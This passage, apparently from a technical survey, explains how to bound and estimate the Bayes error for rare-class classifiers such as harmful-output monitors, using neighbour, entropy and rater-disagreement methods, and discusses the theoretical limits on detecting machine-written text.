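This integral equals 1 − 2E_NN, so the spanning-tree and nearest-neighbour brackets are identical in the limit. Berisha and colleagues prove that the spanning-tree bracket is narrower than the Bhattacharyya bracket when the classes are equally common. Devroye and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour bracket is narrower at every base rate, so the spanning-tree bracket is too, in the limit. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (Sekeh, Oselio and Hero, 2018) extends the spanning-tree method to any number of classes with a single tree.

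The ends of this bracket differ by a factor of at most two, however rare the class, but that is still a wide range here. At a base rate of 1%, the upper end is 1.33%, which is worse than the 1% error from flagging nothing. Using this trivial error as the upper end gives a bracket of 0.67% to 1%, so the best rule removes between 0% and 33% of the trivial error. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same calculation shows that it removes at most 3%. For a hard problem with a rare class, the lower end is therefore the useful one, since it could justify giving up on a set of inputs. For an easier problem, the upper end would help too. If E* were one tenth of π, E_NN would be at most one fifth of π.

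Taking a majority vote among several nearest neighbours narrows the bounds on the Bayes error, E*. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) uses a 1981 result by Devroye for two classes. If E_k is the large-sample error rate of a vote among k neighbours, with k above 2, then E* lies between E_k/(1 + 1/√k) and E_k. With 99 neighbours, the upper bound is about 10% higher than the lower.

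Another bound in the textbook uses only the means and spread of the two classes, with no assumption about their shape. For the bell curves, it gives E_NN ≤ 2π(1 − π)/(1 + π(1 − π)d²). This upper bound is 19% for balanced classes, but it approaches twice the trivial error as π shrinks.

### Bounds from entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a case with posterior probability η, the entropy of its label is

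h(η) = −η·log₂ η − (1 − η)·log₂(1 − η)

The entropy h(η) is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when η is one half. Its average over all cases, H, is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the classifier's input. Since h curves above the straight line from 0 to its peak, min(η, 1 − η) is never more than h(η)/2, so E* ≤ H/2. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (Hu and Xing, 2013) traces this upper bound to a 1965 work by Kovalevskij. The lower bound comes from Robert Fano's 1952 inequality, which for two classes is h(E*) ≥ H.

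The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound grows as the class becomes rarer. In the bell-curve example, it is 2.7 when the classes are balanced, 4.6 at a base rate of 1% and nearly 8 at 0.01%. The score also reduces entropy by a much larger fraction than it reduces the error rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it removes about a third of the uncertainty about the label, from 0.00147 to 0.00100 bits, while the best rule removes only half a percent of the trivial error. Most of this information moves η from one small value to another, still below one half, but it can help a team rank cases for review.

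Hu and Xing improve the upper bound by capping it at the probability of the smaller class, which is the trivial error, and by deriving a curve that is generally lower than Kovalevskij's line. The cap is valid whatever inputs the classifier uses. In the example, it lowers the bound from 2.0% to 1% and from 0.050% to 0.01%.

The new curve is less useful to a developer because it applies to the entropy that remains once the best classifier's yes-or-no decision is known. Anyone who knew how those decisions related to the true labels could calculate the error rate directly. For the entropy that remains once the input is known, Kovalevskij's bound cannot be improved below the cap, because E* is exactly H/2 when every case has an η of 0, ½ or 1.

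### Too few harmful cases

A million outputs at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 contain about 100 harmful ones. The nearest-neighbour estimate depends on how close those 100 are to one another, so the other 999,900 do little to improve it.

Suppose the harmful cases are so spread out that each one's nearest neighbour is harmless. The rule misses all 100 of them and also mislabels every harmless case whose nearest neighbour is harmful, perhaps about 100 more. The measured error rate is then about 2π, and the formula gives a lower bound of about π, which would mean that no classifier can do better than flagging nothing. Random labels would give the same result, as would a problem that a good classifier could solve but whose sample had too few harmful cases to reveal the pattern. For the bell curves, the rule's large-sample error rate is 1.94π, which is hard to tell from 2π with 100 harmful cases.

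Using more neighbours can make this worse. A vote among 201 neighbours flags a case only if at least 101 of them are harmful, and the sample has only 100 harmful cases. The rule therefore flags nothing, its error rate is π, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.93π. A developer would conclude from any sample of this size with 100 harmful cases that at most 7% of the trivial error is removable.

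Having more features adds to the difficulty. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes about four times as many cases with two features, 16 times as many with four, and about a million times as many with 20. Language models' numerical representations of a text often have hundreds of features or more, although the texts may vary along fewer directions. Snapp and Xu, in *Estimating the Bayes Risk from Sample Data*, try to reduce the problem by assuming that the class distributions are smooth. They measure the nearest-neighbour error at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. Renggli and colleagues point out that the number of cases this method needs still grows exponentially with the number of features.

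A developer can avoid the imbalance by keeping only as many harmless cases as harmful ones and estimating the Bayes error for balanced classes. This estimate also gives a lower bound for the original problem. E* is a concave function of the base rate and starts at zero, so up to a base rate of one half it lies on or above the straight line from the origin to its value at balance. The Bayes error at base rate π in this range is therefore at least 2π times the balanced one. For the bell curves, this means that a rule can remove at most 80% of the trivial error at any base rate up to one half. The actual reduction falls to half a percent at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, but the balanced estimate can't show this because the reduction depends on the few harmless cases with very high scores, and a small balanced sample contains almost none of them.

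### Why no estimator comes with a general guarantee

Devroye and colleagues prove that for every estimator of the Bayes error and every sample size, there is a distribution for which the estimate is off by about a quarter on average (see the first section).

If the developer knows π and caps the estimate there, the estimate for a rare class cannot be off by a quarter. The same argument still gives a smaller bound. Suppose each label is harmful with probability π, independently of the input, so that E* equals π. Alternatively, suppose one such random assignment of labels to inputs is fixed permanently, so that a perfect rule exists and E* is 0. As long as no input appears twice, the samples look the same in both situations, so any estimate is off by at least π/2 on average in one of them. Without further assumptions, such a sample cannot show whether a classifier could remove all of the trivial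 error or none of it.

In this proof, the distribution on which the estimator does badly depends on the sample size, whereas a developer has one fixed problem. *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) shows that no rate of convergence holds for all distributions, even when the distribution stays fixed as data accumulate. For any sequence of estimators, one for each sample size, and any sequence of error margins that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some single distribution makes the expected error at least as large as the margin at infinitely many sample sizes. An estimator may still converge to the right answer, but nobody can say in advance how much data will be enough for all distributions.

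Both theorems are about the worst case, and the first proof uses distributions that are as irregular as possible. Real data may be much smoother, so only experiments can show whether the estimators work in practice.

### Tests on simulated and real data

With simulated data, researchers know the true Bayes error and can check an estimate against it. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* compared nearest-neighbour, spanning-tree and density-based estimators on four arrangements of two classes, from two simple clusters to concentric spheres. The true error ranged from 1% to 49%, and each test used about 2,500 simulated samples. The modest target was for 95% of the estimation errors to fall within a range less than five percentage points wide. To meet it across all four arrangements, the best estimators needed 1,000 cases per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500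 with four.

Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall. The spanning tree's lower bound was sometimes the best estimate when there were more features, but it often overestimated the Bayes error. One method that estimated the two densities directly did well with two features, but its typical error was almost 29 points with ten.

These simulations always used classes of equal size. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 2,500 harmful cases would take 25 million outputs. E* would also be at most 0.01%, so a range five percentage points wide would be too wide to be useful. The estimation errors might shrink along with E*, but the simulations did not test this.

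The study tried every odd number of neighbours from 1 to 199 and kept the one with the lowest error rate. This worked well in the study but could fail for a rare class. The procedure would often choose a number so large that the classifier flags nothing, because flagging nothing has an error rate of π, the frequency of the class, while using a single neighbour can give an error rate of nearly 2π.

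The Bayes error of real data is unknown, so Renggli and colleagues test whether an estimate changes correctly when they add noise. Their benchmark, FeeBee, replaces each label, with probability λ, by a random one. With two classes, this raises the Bayes error from E* to E* + λ(½ − E*). E* must be between zero and the error rate of the best known classifier, which gives a range of possible values at every noise level. FeeBee scores an estimator by how far its bounds fall outside this range. A score of 0 is best, and random guessing scores 1.

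Seven estimators were tested on three image datasets and three text datasets. The table gives scores for the lower and upper bounds from three methods on four of these datasets.

| Dataset | Error of best known classifier | One neighbour | Several neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.13% | 0.02 and 0.32 | 0.02 and 0.09 | 0.03 and 0.33 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 0.5% | 0.05 and 0.37 | 0.03 and 0.15 | 0.07 and 0.39 |
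| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.79% | 0.25 and 0.60 | 0.25 and 0.43 | 0.16 and 0.51 |
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | 3.2% | 0.32 and 0.63 | 0.29 and 0.48 | 0.44 and 0.73 |

No estimator was best for both bounds. The results were much worse on the two sets of film reviews, the only two-class problems in the benchmark and the closest to a monitor's task. Even these scores overstate the methods' performance, because they use the settings that turned out best for each method and dataset. Renggli and colleagues found that only the single-neighbour and spanning-tree methods let a user choose nearly optimal settings for the lower bound without using the benchmark.

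Most of the penalty on these methods' lower bounds came from values above the band, where the bounds were higher than error rates that existing classifiers had already achieved. Too small a sample of harmful cases also pushes the estimate up. A developer who trusted such a bound might abandon a problem that a better classifier could solve.

An ordinary classifier often gives a better upper bound than the single-neighbour method. On Yelp reviews with five classes, the upper bound from logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored 0.10, compared with 0.38 for the single-neighbour bound. Logistic regression has no comparable guarantee for a lower bound, and when the researchers made a lower bound by scaling down its error rate, it was worse than the single-neighbour one.

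All the methods needed a pretrained model or some other procedure to convert the raw data into more manageable features. An upper bound on the Bayes error for those features also holds for the original text, because any classifier that uses the features is also a classifier of the text. A lower bound need not hold for the text, because the conversion may have discarded information that separates the classes. Even if it is correct for the features, it applies only to monitors that use the same ones.

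In a 2025 paper, Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee to compare estimates based on soft labels, which give each case a probability instead of a yes or no. FeeBee depends on having a strong classifier for comparison. On the Yelp reviews, where the best known error rate was 27.8%, the band was so wide that one method got a perfect score for its lower bound even though its estimates clearly did not follow the changes in noise.

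FeeBee would also need a different kind of noise to test estimators on rare classes. If one output in 10,000 is harmful and the benchmark replaces 10% of labels at random, about 5% of outputs end up labeled harmful, and 99.8% of those are harmless. The estimator is then tested on data where the harmful label is 500 times as common as before. Renggli and colleagues mention that noise could affect some classes more than others, but they chose the simplest scheme, and none of their six datasets has a rare class.

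## Estimating the Bayes error from human disagreement

The methods in the previous section have one yes-or-no label per case and must infer η from neighbouring cases. If many people label the same case, the share who call it positive is a direct estimate of η. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed averaging the doubt in these soft labels, where the doubt about a case is the smaller of η and 1 − η:

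estimate of E* = (1/n) · Σ min(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ)

Suppose 30%, 5% and 100% of raters say that three photographs, respectively, show an animal. The shares of raters who disagree with the majority are then 0.30, 0.05 and 0, and their average, 11.7%, is the estimate of the Bayes error. The formula doesn't use the photographs, so it works equally well for any number of features. A hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence without releasing any patient's records.

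The main test used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. It adds human judgments to the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels square and show objects from ten classes, such as cats and trucks. In total, 2,571 online workers made 511,400 judgments, 47 to 63 for each photograph. Peterson and colleagues liked the low resolution because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs, so collecting 50 answers for each would add little information. Ishida and colleagues made two-class problems by merging the ten classes into two groups in four different ways.

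### How many raters are enough

With too few raters, the estimate is too low. Suppose η is one half for a photograph. Two raters will agree half of the time, giving an estimated doubt of 0, and disagree half of the time, giving 0.5. The average is 0.25, half the true value. A single rater always gives 0. With 50 raters the average is 0.444, or 11% too low, and an η of one half is the worst case. For other values of η, the average is too low only because the majority of raters sometimes choose the less probable class. At an η of 0.4, 50 raters understate the doubt by only about 1%.

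Mathematical guarantees have been much weaker than this. Ushio and colleagues (2025) calculate that the earlier proof allows a bias of up to 0.557 for 10,000 photographs with 50 raters each. (The formula that Ishida and colleagues print gives 0.415.) Both figures are nearly useless, since E* is never above 0.5. The new proof lowers the limit to 0.00276 by using the Vision Transformer image model's 0.05% error rate, mentioned in the first section. That error rate means that the average doubt is at most 0.0005, so no more than about 0.8% of the photographs can have a doubt of 0.06 or higher. The bias is at most 0.177 for each of those photographs and at most 0.0013 for each of the others. Weighting these two limits by their shares of the photographs gives 0.00276.

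This bound is 200 times tighter, but it still adds nothing for these photographs, because the estimate cannot fall below zero and so cannot understate E* by more than E* itself, which is at most 0.0005. The bound is loose because of the way it is proved. The estimator itself does well with 50 raters, provided that each one answers independently and says "animal" with probability η.

### A model that beat the limit

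CIFAR-10H raters did not meet that last condition. In all four groupings, the estimated Bayes error was higher than the Vision Transformer's actual error rate, which is impossible for a true Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted to a much-used test set. The model's error rate rose slightly on a version of the test set without near-copies of training photographs, and rose more on new photographs, but stayed below the estimate on both.

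They traced the problem to the soft labels. CIFAR-10's original labels began as the search terms used to find each photograph, and people then only had to remove the photographs that didn't match. The CIFAR-10H raters had to choose one of ten classes from the shrunken image alone. They were less certain, and their uncertainty raised the formula's estimate of the Bayes error.

The Vision Transformer also classified the shrunken photographs, so its low error rate shows that the pixels nearly always determine the original label, even when people cannot tell what it is. Disagreement between raters measures how much information the raters can extract from a photograph. A model can have an error rate below the estimate if it extracts more information from the same pixels or has inputs that the raters lacked.

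Ishida and colleagues then scored the model against labels drawn at random from the raters' answers. Its error rate was equal to the estimate or slightly above it, and they concluded that such models had reached, or nearly reached, the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H. This conclusion holds for predicting a random rater's answer, which is a different task from identifying what a photograph shows. If a photograph shows an animal and 80% of raters say so, a model that classifies it correctly will still disagree with about a fifth of the drawn labels. The estimate is informative for the task of predicting raters' answers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, a simple image model had an error rate of 3.85% against a limit of 3.48%, so about a tenth of its error was reducible.

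### Calibrated labels can still mislead

Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating the soft labels does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Calibrating means adjusting the labels until 30% of the cases labelled 0.3 are positive, and so on for every other value. Their counterexample has two equally common classes that never overlap, so E* is 0. If every case gets a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, because half of the cases are positive, but the estimate is 0.5.

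Calibrated soft labels give an estimate of the Bayes error for a classifier that sees only the soft label. Since discarding information never lowers the Bayes error, this estimate can be too high but, with enough cases, not too low. For example, if a rare class has base rate π, giving every case the soft label π is perfectly calibrated, but the estimate is then π, which would mean that no classifier could do better than flagging nothing.

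The same limitation applies to a study of peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Ishida and colleagues calibrated the reviewers' average scores against the decisions to accept or reject, and estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. The labels are the conference's decisions, so the estimate measures how well an average score can predict a decision. A rule that also used the text of the reviews might predict it better. The estimate does not measure how often an ideal reviewer would reject good papers or accept bad ones, although Ushio and colleagues, who repeated the analysis with more years, describe it that way.

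Ushio and colleagues use isotonic calibration to estimate E* itself. The method needs one true label for each case, and soft labels that rank the cases correctly by η even if their values are wrong. It sorts the cases by soft label and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the true labels in squared error. It then takes the smaller of p and 1 − p for each fitted probability p, and averages the results. Suppose six sorted cases have the true labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method pools them and gives both a probability of one half. The fitted sequence is 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, and the estimate is one sixth. They prove that the estimate converges to E* as the number of cases n grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3).

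On CIFAR-10, every calibration method tested gave a far more reasonable estimate of the Bayes error than the raw soft labels did. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most datasets in the FeeBee benchmark. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, did much worse on several of them and performed poorly even on simulated data that matched its assumptions.

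The ranking condition is strong. If people are confident that a blurred deer is a truck while the pixels show otherwise, the ranking is wrong, and the estimate will again be too high. Developers who use a model's probabilities as soft labels face another problem, because they partly choose the scale of those probabilities. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) derives an exact law for how the estimate changes under temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides a model's raw scores by a constant. Dividing by two lowers a probability of 90% to 75%, which raises the doubt from 0.10 to 0.25 without changing the ranking.

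### Sample sizes for a rare class

The Bayes error E* is at most the base rate π, so a possible bias of 0.00276 is larger than the whole Bayes error of any problem with a base rate below about 0.27%. Recalculating the bound on the bias for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 lowers it to about 0.0012, which is still 12 times π. The direct calculation is more useful here because it limits the understatement to at most 11% of E* at any base rate.

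The estimate also requires many cases. Ishida and colleagues prove that with n exact soft labels, it is within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of E* with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating E* to within 0.00001, a tenth of a base rate of 1 in 10,000, would therefore take 4.6 billion cases at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the soft labels vary as much as possible. When the class is this rare, few cases can be very uncertain, and the usual normal approximation gives a requirement of at most about 1.9 million cases. With 50 raters per case, that is nearly 100 million judgments. The CIFAR-10H workers earned $1.50 for 200 photographs. At that rate, the judgments would cost about $720,000, but reading a chatbot's output takes longer than glancing at a photograph.

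The same paper has a formula that needs only cases from the rare class. Written with r for the value of η at a harmful case, it is

E* = π × average over harmful cases of min(1, (1 − r)/r)

If r is one half or less, the best rule misses the case, which counts as one mistake. If r is 0.8, the best rule flags the case, but it also flags one harmless case that looks the same for every four harmful ones, so each harmful case adds a quarter of a mistake. The average number of mistakes per harmful case is therefore the Bayes error as a fraction of the trivial error, which Drummond and Holte's cost curves also measure. Because the formula uses only harmful cases, about 185 of them would be enough to estimate E* to within 0.00001 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

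This is far fewer than 4.6 billion, but the 185 cases have to be a random sample of all harmful ones. Finding them by random search would mean checking about 1.85 million outputs. The developer also has to know π and the exact value of r for each case. That value depends on how many harmless outputs in live traffic look the same as the case, which a rater who reads only the harmful case can hardly judge.

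### What the soft labels show when E* shows nothing

If η is below one half for every case, the best rule flags nothing and the Bayes error E* equals the base rate π. The estimator then averages the soft labels, so its result doesn't depend on how well they separate the cases, even though the labels can be very informative. For example, if 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and every output has an exact soft label below one half, the estimate is about 0.001 however well the labels separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

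| Soft label | Outputs | Harmful | Recall if this row and those above are flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 30 | 3 | 70% | 17.5% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 90% | 3.75% |
| about 0.0001 | 9,760 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% |

The Bayes error is 0.1%, the same as the base rate. Yet a team that reads the 40 highest-ranked outputs will find 7 of the 10 harmful ones on average. Without the labels, it would have to read about 7,000 to find as many. Flagging the highest-ranked cases gives the best precision for a given number of flags, so the table also gives a limit for every monitor with the same inputs. At 70% recall, for example, precision cannot exceed 17.5%.

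Ushio and colleagues (2026) derive estimators of this kind for two summary measures. The lowest possible balanced error rate is the average of ½·min(η/π, (1 − η)/(1 − π)), which is 6.2% in the example. The highest possible AUROC comes from a similar formula over pairs of cases and is about 0.95. If π is known and the soft labels are exact, about 4,600 cases are enough to guarantee that the estimate of the balanced error rate is within one percentage point at any base rate. The same guarantee for AUROC requires more cases as the class becomes rarer, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 it takes about 37 million to be within 0.01.

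Raters cannot supply soft labels that exact. With 50 raters, the only possible values are 0, 2%, 4% and so on. An output with an η of 1% gets no votes 61% of the time, and then looks the same as one with an η of 0.01%, so the bottom two rows of the table would largely merge. Isotonic calibration could help restore the scale, but for corrupted soft labels the guarantees in the 2026 paper contain a factor of roughly 1/π, which is 10,000 for a class with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The paper's simulated test used a base rate of 20%.

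Ushio and colleagues remove the obstacle that kept FeeBee from testing estimators on rare classes. They let the random replacement labels have any mean, and setting it to the base rate keeps the class as rare as it was.

Raters' careless mistakes distort the estimate more. If raters recognise 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1.009% of their judgments will be flags, nearly all of them wrong. A developer who averaged the soft labels would estimate a base rate, and probably a Bayes error, about 100 times too high.

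*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses a standard correction for raters whose error rates are known, which subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share and divides the result by recall minus the false positive rate. Here it gives a base rate of (0.010089 − 0.01)/0.89, or exactly 1 in 10,000. If the developer thought the false positive rate was 1.01% instead of 1%, the corrected base rate would be negative. Measuring the false positive rate with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points would take about 100 million judgments on outputs known to be harmless.

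### Why people disagree about harmful text

Raters disagree about harmful text far more than about photographs of trucks. Researchers often report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects earlier results of 0.5 for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, 0.38 for hate speech among researchers who already knew the definition, and 0.25 for toxic tweets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.46 for HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset.

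Some of this disagreement comes from slips that the same rater would not repeat, and these are not irreducible error. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues developed disagreement deconvolution, which tries to separate such slips from a rater's stable opinion. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes its aim as a more realistic estimate of how well models can perform when people's labels vary. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applied a deconvolution to labels for irony and offensiveness and found that much of the raw disagreement was noise, so an estimate that counted all of it would overstate the irreducible error.

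The same paper shows how uncertain such estimates are. For emotions in online comments, its ratio of the estimated limit to a classifier's actual error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator, so the reducible share could be anywhere from most of the error to none of it. The paper's only confident claim is that at least about a third of the error is irreducible.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement over AI safety labels: raters misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, the policy is ambiguous, or raters hold different values. They studied DICES, a set of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation has ratings from 123 people and a reference label from safety experts. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicts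 the rater's labels from the text's content, and compared it with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user's messages were harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's replies. Clearer instructions would fix this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly settle either case. The evidence that differing values cause disagreement is more anecdotal. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject. Millennials tended to rate this reply as unsafe, while older raters tended to find it acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy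 often means choosing between values.

Other work supports the distinction, but findings vary on which differences between people matter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. According to research cited in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographic groups do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), even specialists disagreed about the safety of mental-health chatbots, because they worked from different clinical frameworks and norms.

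Widespread disagreement among raters more likely means that the question is ambiguous or has no answer than that the raters made errors. Managers of labelling projects often treat all low agreement as error, according to research cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026). A developer could check whether it is error by asking the same raters again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of each rater, and noise that changes from one session to the next. Only the noise should make raters contradict their own earlier answers.

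Replacing people with language models does not remove the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues had five models from 2024 and 2025 label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of them. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), models disagreed with human raters mainly on items where the humans disagreed with one another.

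### Which disagreement belongs in the Bayes error

How much of this disagreement is irreducible depends on how the developer defines the true label. Suppose 40% of a large population would call a text harmful, and the raters make no careless mistakes. If the true label is the opinion of a person chosen at random, η is 0.4 and the text adds 0.4 to the sum of doubts. If it is the majority's opinion, η is 0 and the text adds nothing. If one objection is enough to make a text harmful, η is 1 and the text again adds nothing.

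Under the first definition, differences in values are irreducible for a monitor that sees only the text, but a monitor that is also told whose opinion it has to predict can do better. Ambiguity is irreducible only as long as the policy stays the same. If the developers of the DICES policy had ruled that changing the subject is a safe reply, raters who followed the ruling would have agreed about those conversations, and the Bayes error would have fallen without any change to the classifier. Careless mistakes count toward the Bayes error only if the monitor's job is to predict them.

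All three definitions make "harmful" a matter of opinion, which raters can supply. If "harmful" instead means that somebody later comes to harm, raters' disagreement measures only how unsure they are, and the true labels required for isotonic calibration do not exist until the outcome is known.

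## Detecting machine-written text and leaked data

Whether a person or a language model wrote a text is usually a matter of fact, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a text is harmful. A detector of machine-written text makes mistakes either because people and models sometimes write similar texts or because the detector is worse than it could be. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much of the difficulty comes from this similarity.

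### What total variation allows

Total variation (TV) limits the gap between any rule's recall and its false positive rate, so every detector of machine-written text satisfies, at every threshold,

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC, which equals the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate f. Since recall can exceed neither f + TV nor 1, the area is at most

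∫₀¹ min(f + TV, 1) df = ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine-written text is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875 or catch more than 51% of machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate. Reaching 90% recall at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

A detector can reach these limits for some pairs of distributions. For example, half of the machine's texts might be ones that no person would write, half of the human texts might be ones that no model would write, and the remaining texts might have the same distribution. For most pairs, even the best possible detector falls short of the limits, especially at the low false positive rates that a rare class requires. The table compares the limits with the best possible detector for two bell curves whose TV is also 0.5.

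| False positive rate | Highest recall that a TV of 0.5 allows | Best recall for the bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 60% | 53% |
| 1% | 51% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 50.01% | 0.9% |

The best AUROC for these curves is 0.83. For any pair of distributions, the best AUROC is at least ½ + TV/2, which is 0.75 here. A low TV rules out a good detector, but a moderate TV does not guarantee one good enough for a rare class.

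### Will models become undetectable?

The limits hold for any two distributions, but researchers disagree about how large the total variation distance (TV) is between real human and machine-written text. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV will shrink as language models get better at imitating human text. At a TV of 0.2, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.68, and at 0 no detector can do better than chance. They conclude that reliable detection will become increasingly difficult.

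They tested the assumption in two ways. In a toy experiment, they generated sequences of three symbols from a known random process, trained small neural networks on 20,000 of them, and calculated TV exactly. Larger networks came closer to the true distribution. Real passages are too varied for this calculation, so to test GPT-2, an early language model, they sorted its vocabulary into five groups and replaced each word or word fragment with its group's label. The estimated TV between the label sequences from GPT-2 and those from web text fell steadily from the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest.

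The GPT-2 result is weak evidence. Using only five labels discards most of the information that could distinguish two texts, which can lower the total variation distance (TV) but never raise it. The TV between label sequences is therefore a lower bound on the TV between the texts, and it can fall while the TV between the texts stays the same.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls convergence with human writing "the intended goal of LLM training". That is roughly true of the first stage, in which a model learns to predict human text. Developers then train chatbots to give answers that users find helpful, which can make the chatbots write less like ordinary people.

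In late 2026, detectors could still distinguish text by people from text that models wrote without human help. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction and other writing. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model with a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. (One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer.) Since recall minus the false positive rate is a lower bound on TV, the TV for these collections was at least about 0.97, and the Bayes error for balanced classes was at most about 1.5%.

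Models also have recognisable styles. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right developer for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The result depends on what counts as machine-written. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5% of texts in which a model supplied both the ideas and the prose, but only 81% of those in which a model wrote up or polished a person's ideas. In some of the polished texts, only about 2% of the words differed from the original. Missing such a text may be an error only because the benchmark counts even lightly edited text as machine-written.

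### Evidence from many texts

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit for a single text but object that a detector can often use several. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect many of its posts. If the texts come from the same source and are independent, the evidence accumulates quickly.

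The overlap coefficient from the Bhattacharyya bound, ρ = ∫ √(p1(x)·p0(x)) dx, gives a short proof. For a single text and balanced classes, that bound is the same as 1 − TV ≤ ρ. For n independent texts, the probabilities multiply, and the overlap coefficient becomes ρⁿ. Writing TVₙ for the total variation between n human texts and n machine texts gives

1 − TVₙ ≤ ρⁿ

If the two distributions differ, ρ is below 1 and TVₙ approaches 1 as n grows. Chakraborty and colleagues give a more exact exponential rate, which uses the best weight α from the Chernoff bound and is at least as fast as the rate based on ρ.

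Suppose TV is 0.1 for a single text, so that no detector's AUROC can exceed 0.595. The number of texts that would raise the best AUROC to 0.9 depends on how the distributions differ:

- If one machine text in ten contains a phrase that no person would write, and the texts are otherwise alike, 16 are enough.
- If the evidence follows two bell curves, it takes slightly more than 50.
- For any pair of distributions with this TV, 321 are enough, because ρ is never more than √(1 − TV²).

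Chakraborty and colleagues state in their theorem that detection requires a number of samples proportional to 1/TV², but their proof shows only that this many samples are enough. The proof also assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC limit, which is false for the bell curves. Correcting this changes the constants but not the main conclusion.

Their experiments support the conclusion less clearly. In one, a simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two. If 0.73 had been the best possible result for one passage, TV would have been at most 0.46, and a second independent passage could not have raised the AUROC above 0.96. Sampling error aside, some of the improvement must have another cause. The classifier may have used single passages poorly, or pairs in the training and test data may have shared passages.

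In another experiment, the best possible AUROC, estimated from the frequencies of word sequences, rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample of a thousand passages, so even two samples from the same author would seem to have little overlap. This method therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of longer sequences.

### When the texts are not independent

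Sadasivan and colleagues reply that independent texts are often unavailable. Sentences in the same document depend on one another, and a teacher can't reasonably ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent sentences, but their proof covers only weak dependence. For example, if sentences come in groups of ten on the same topic and TV is 0.1, the proof holds only if the dependence is below about 0.06 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (strongest dependence).

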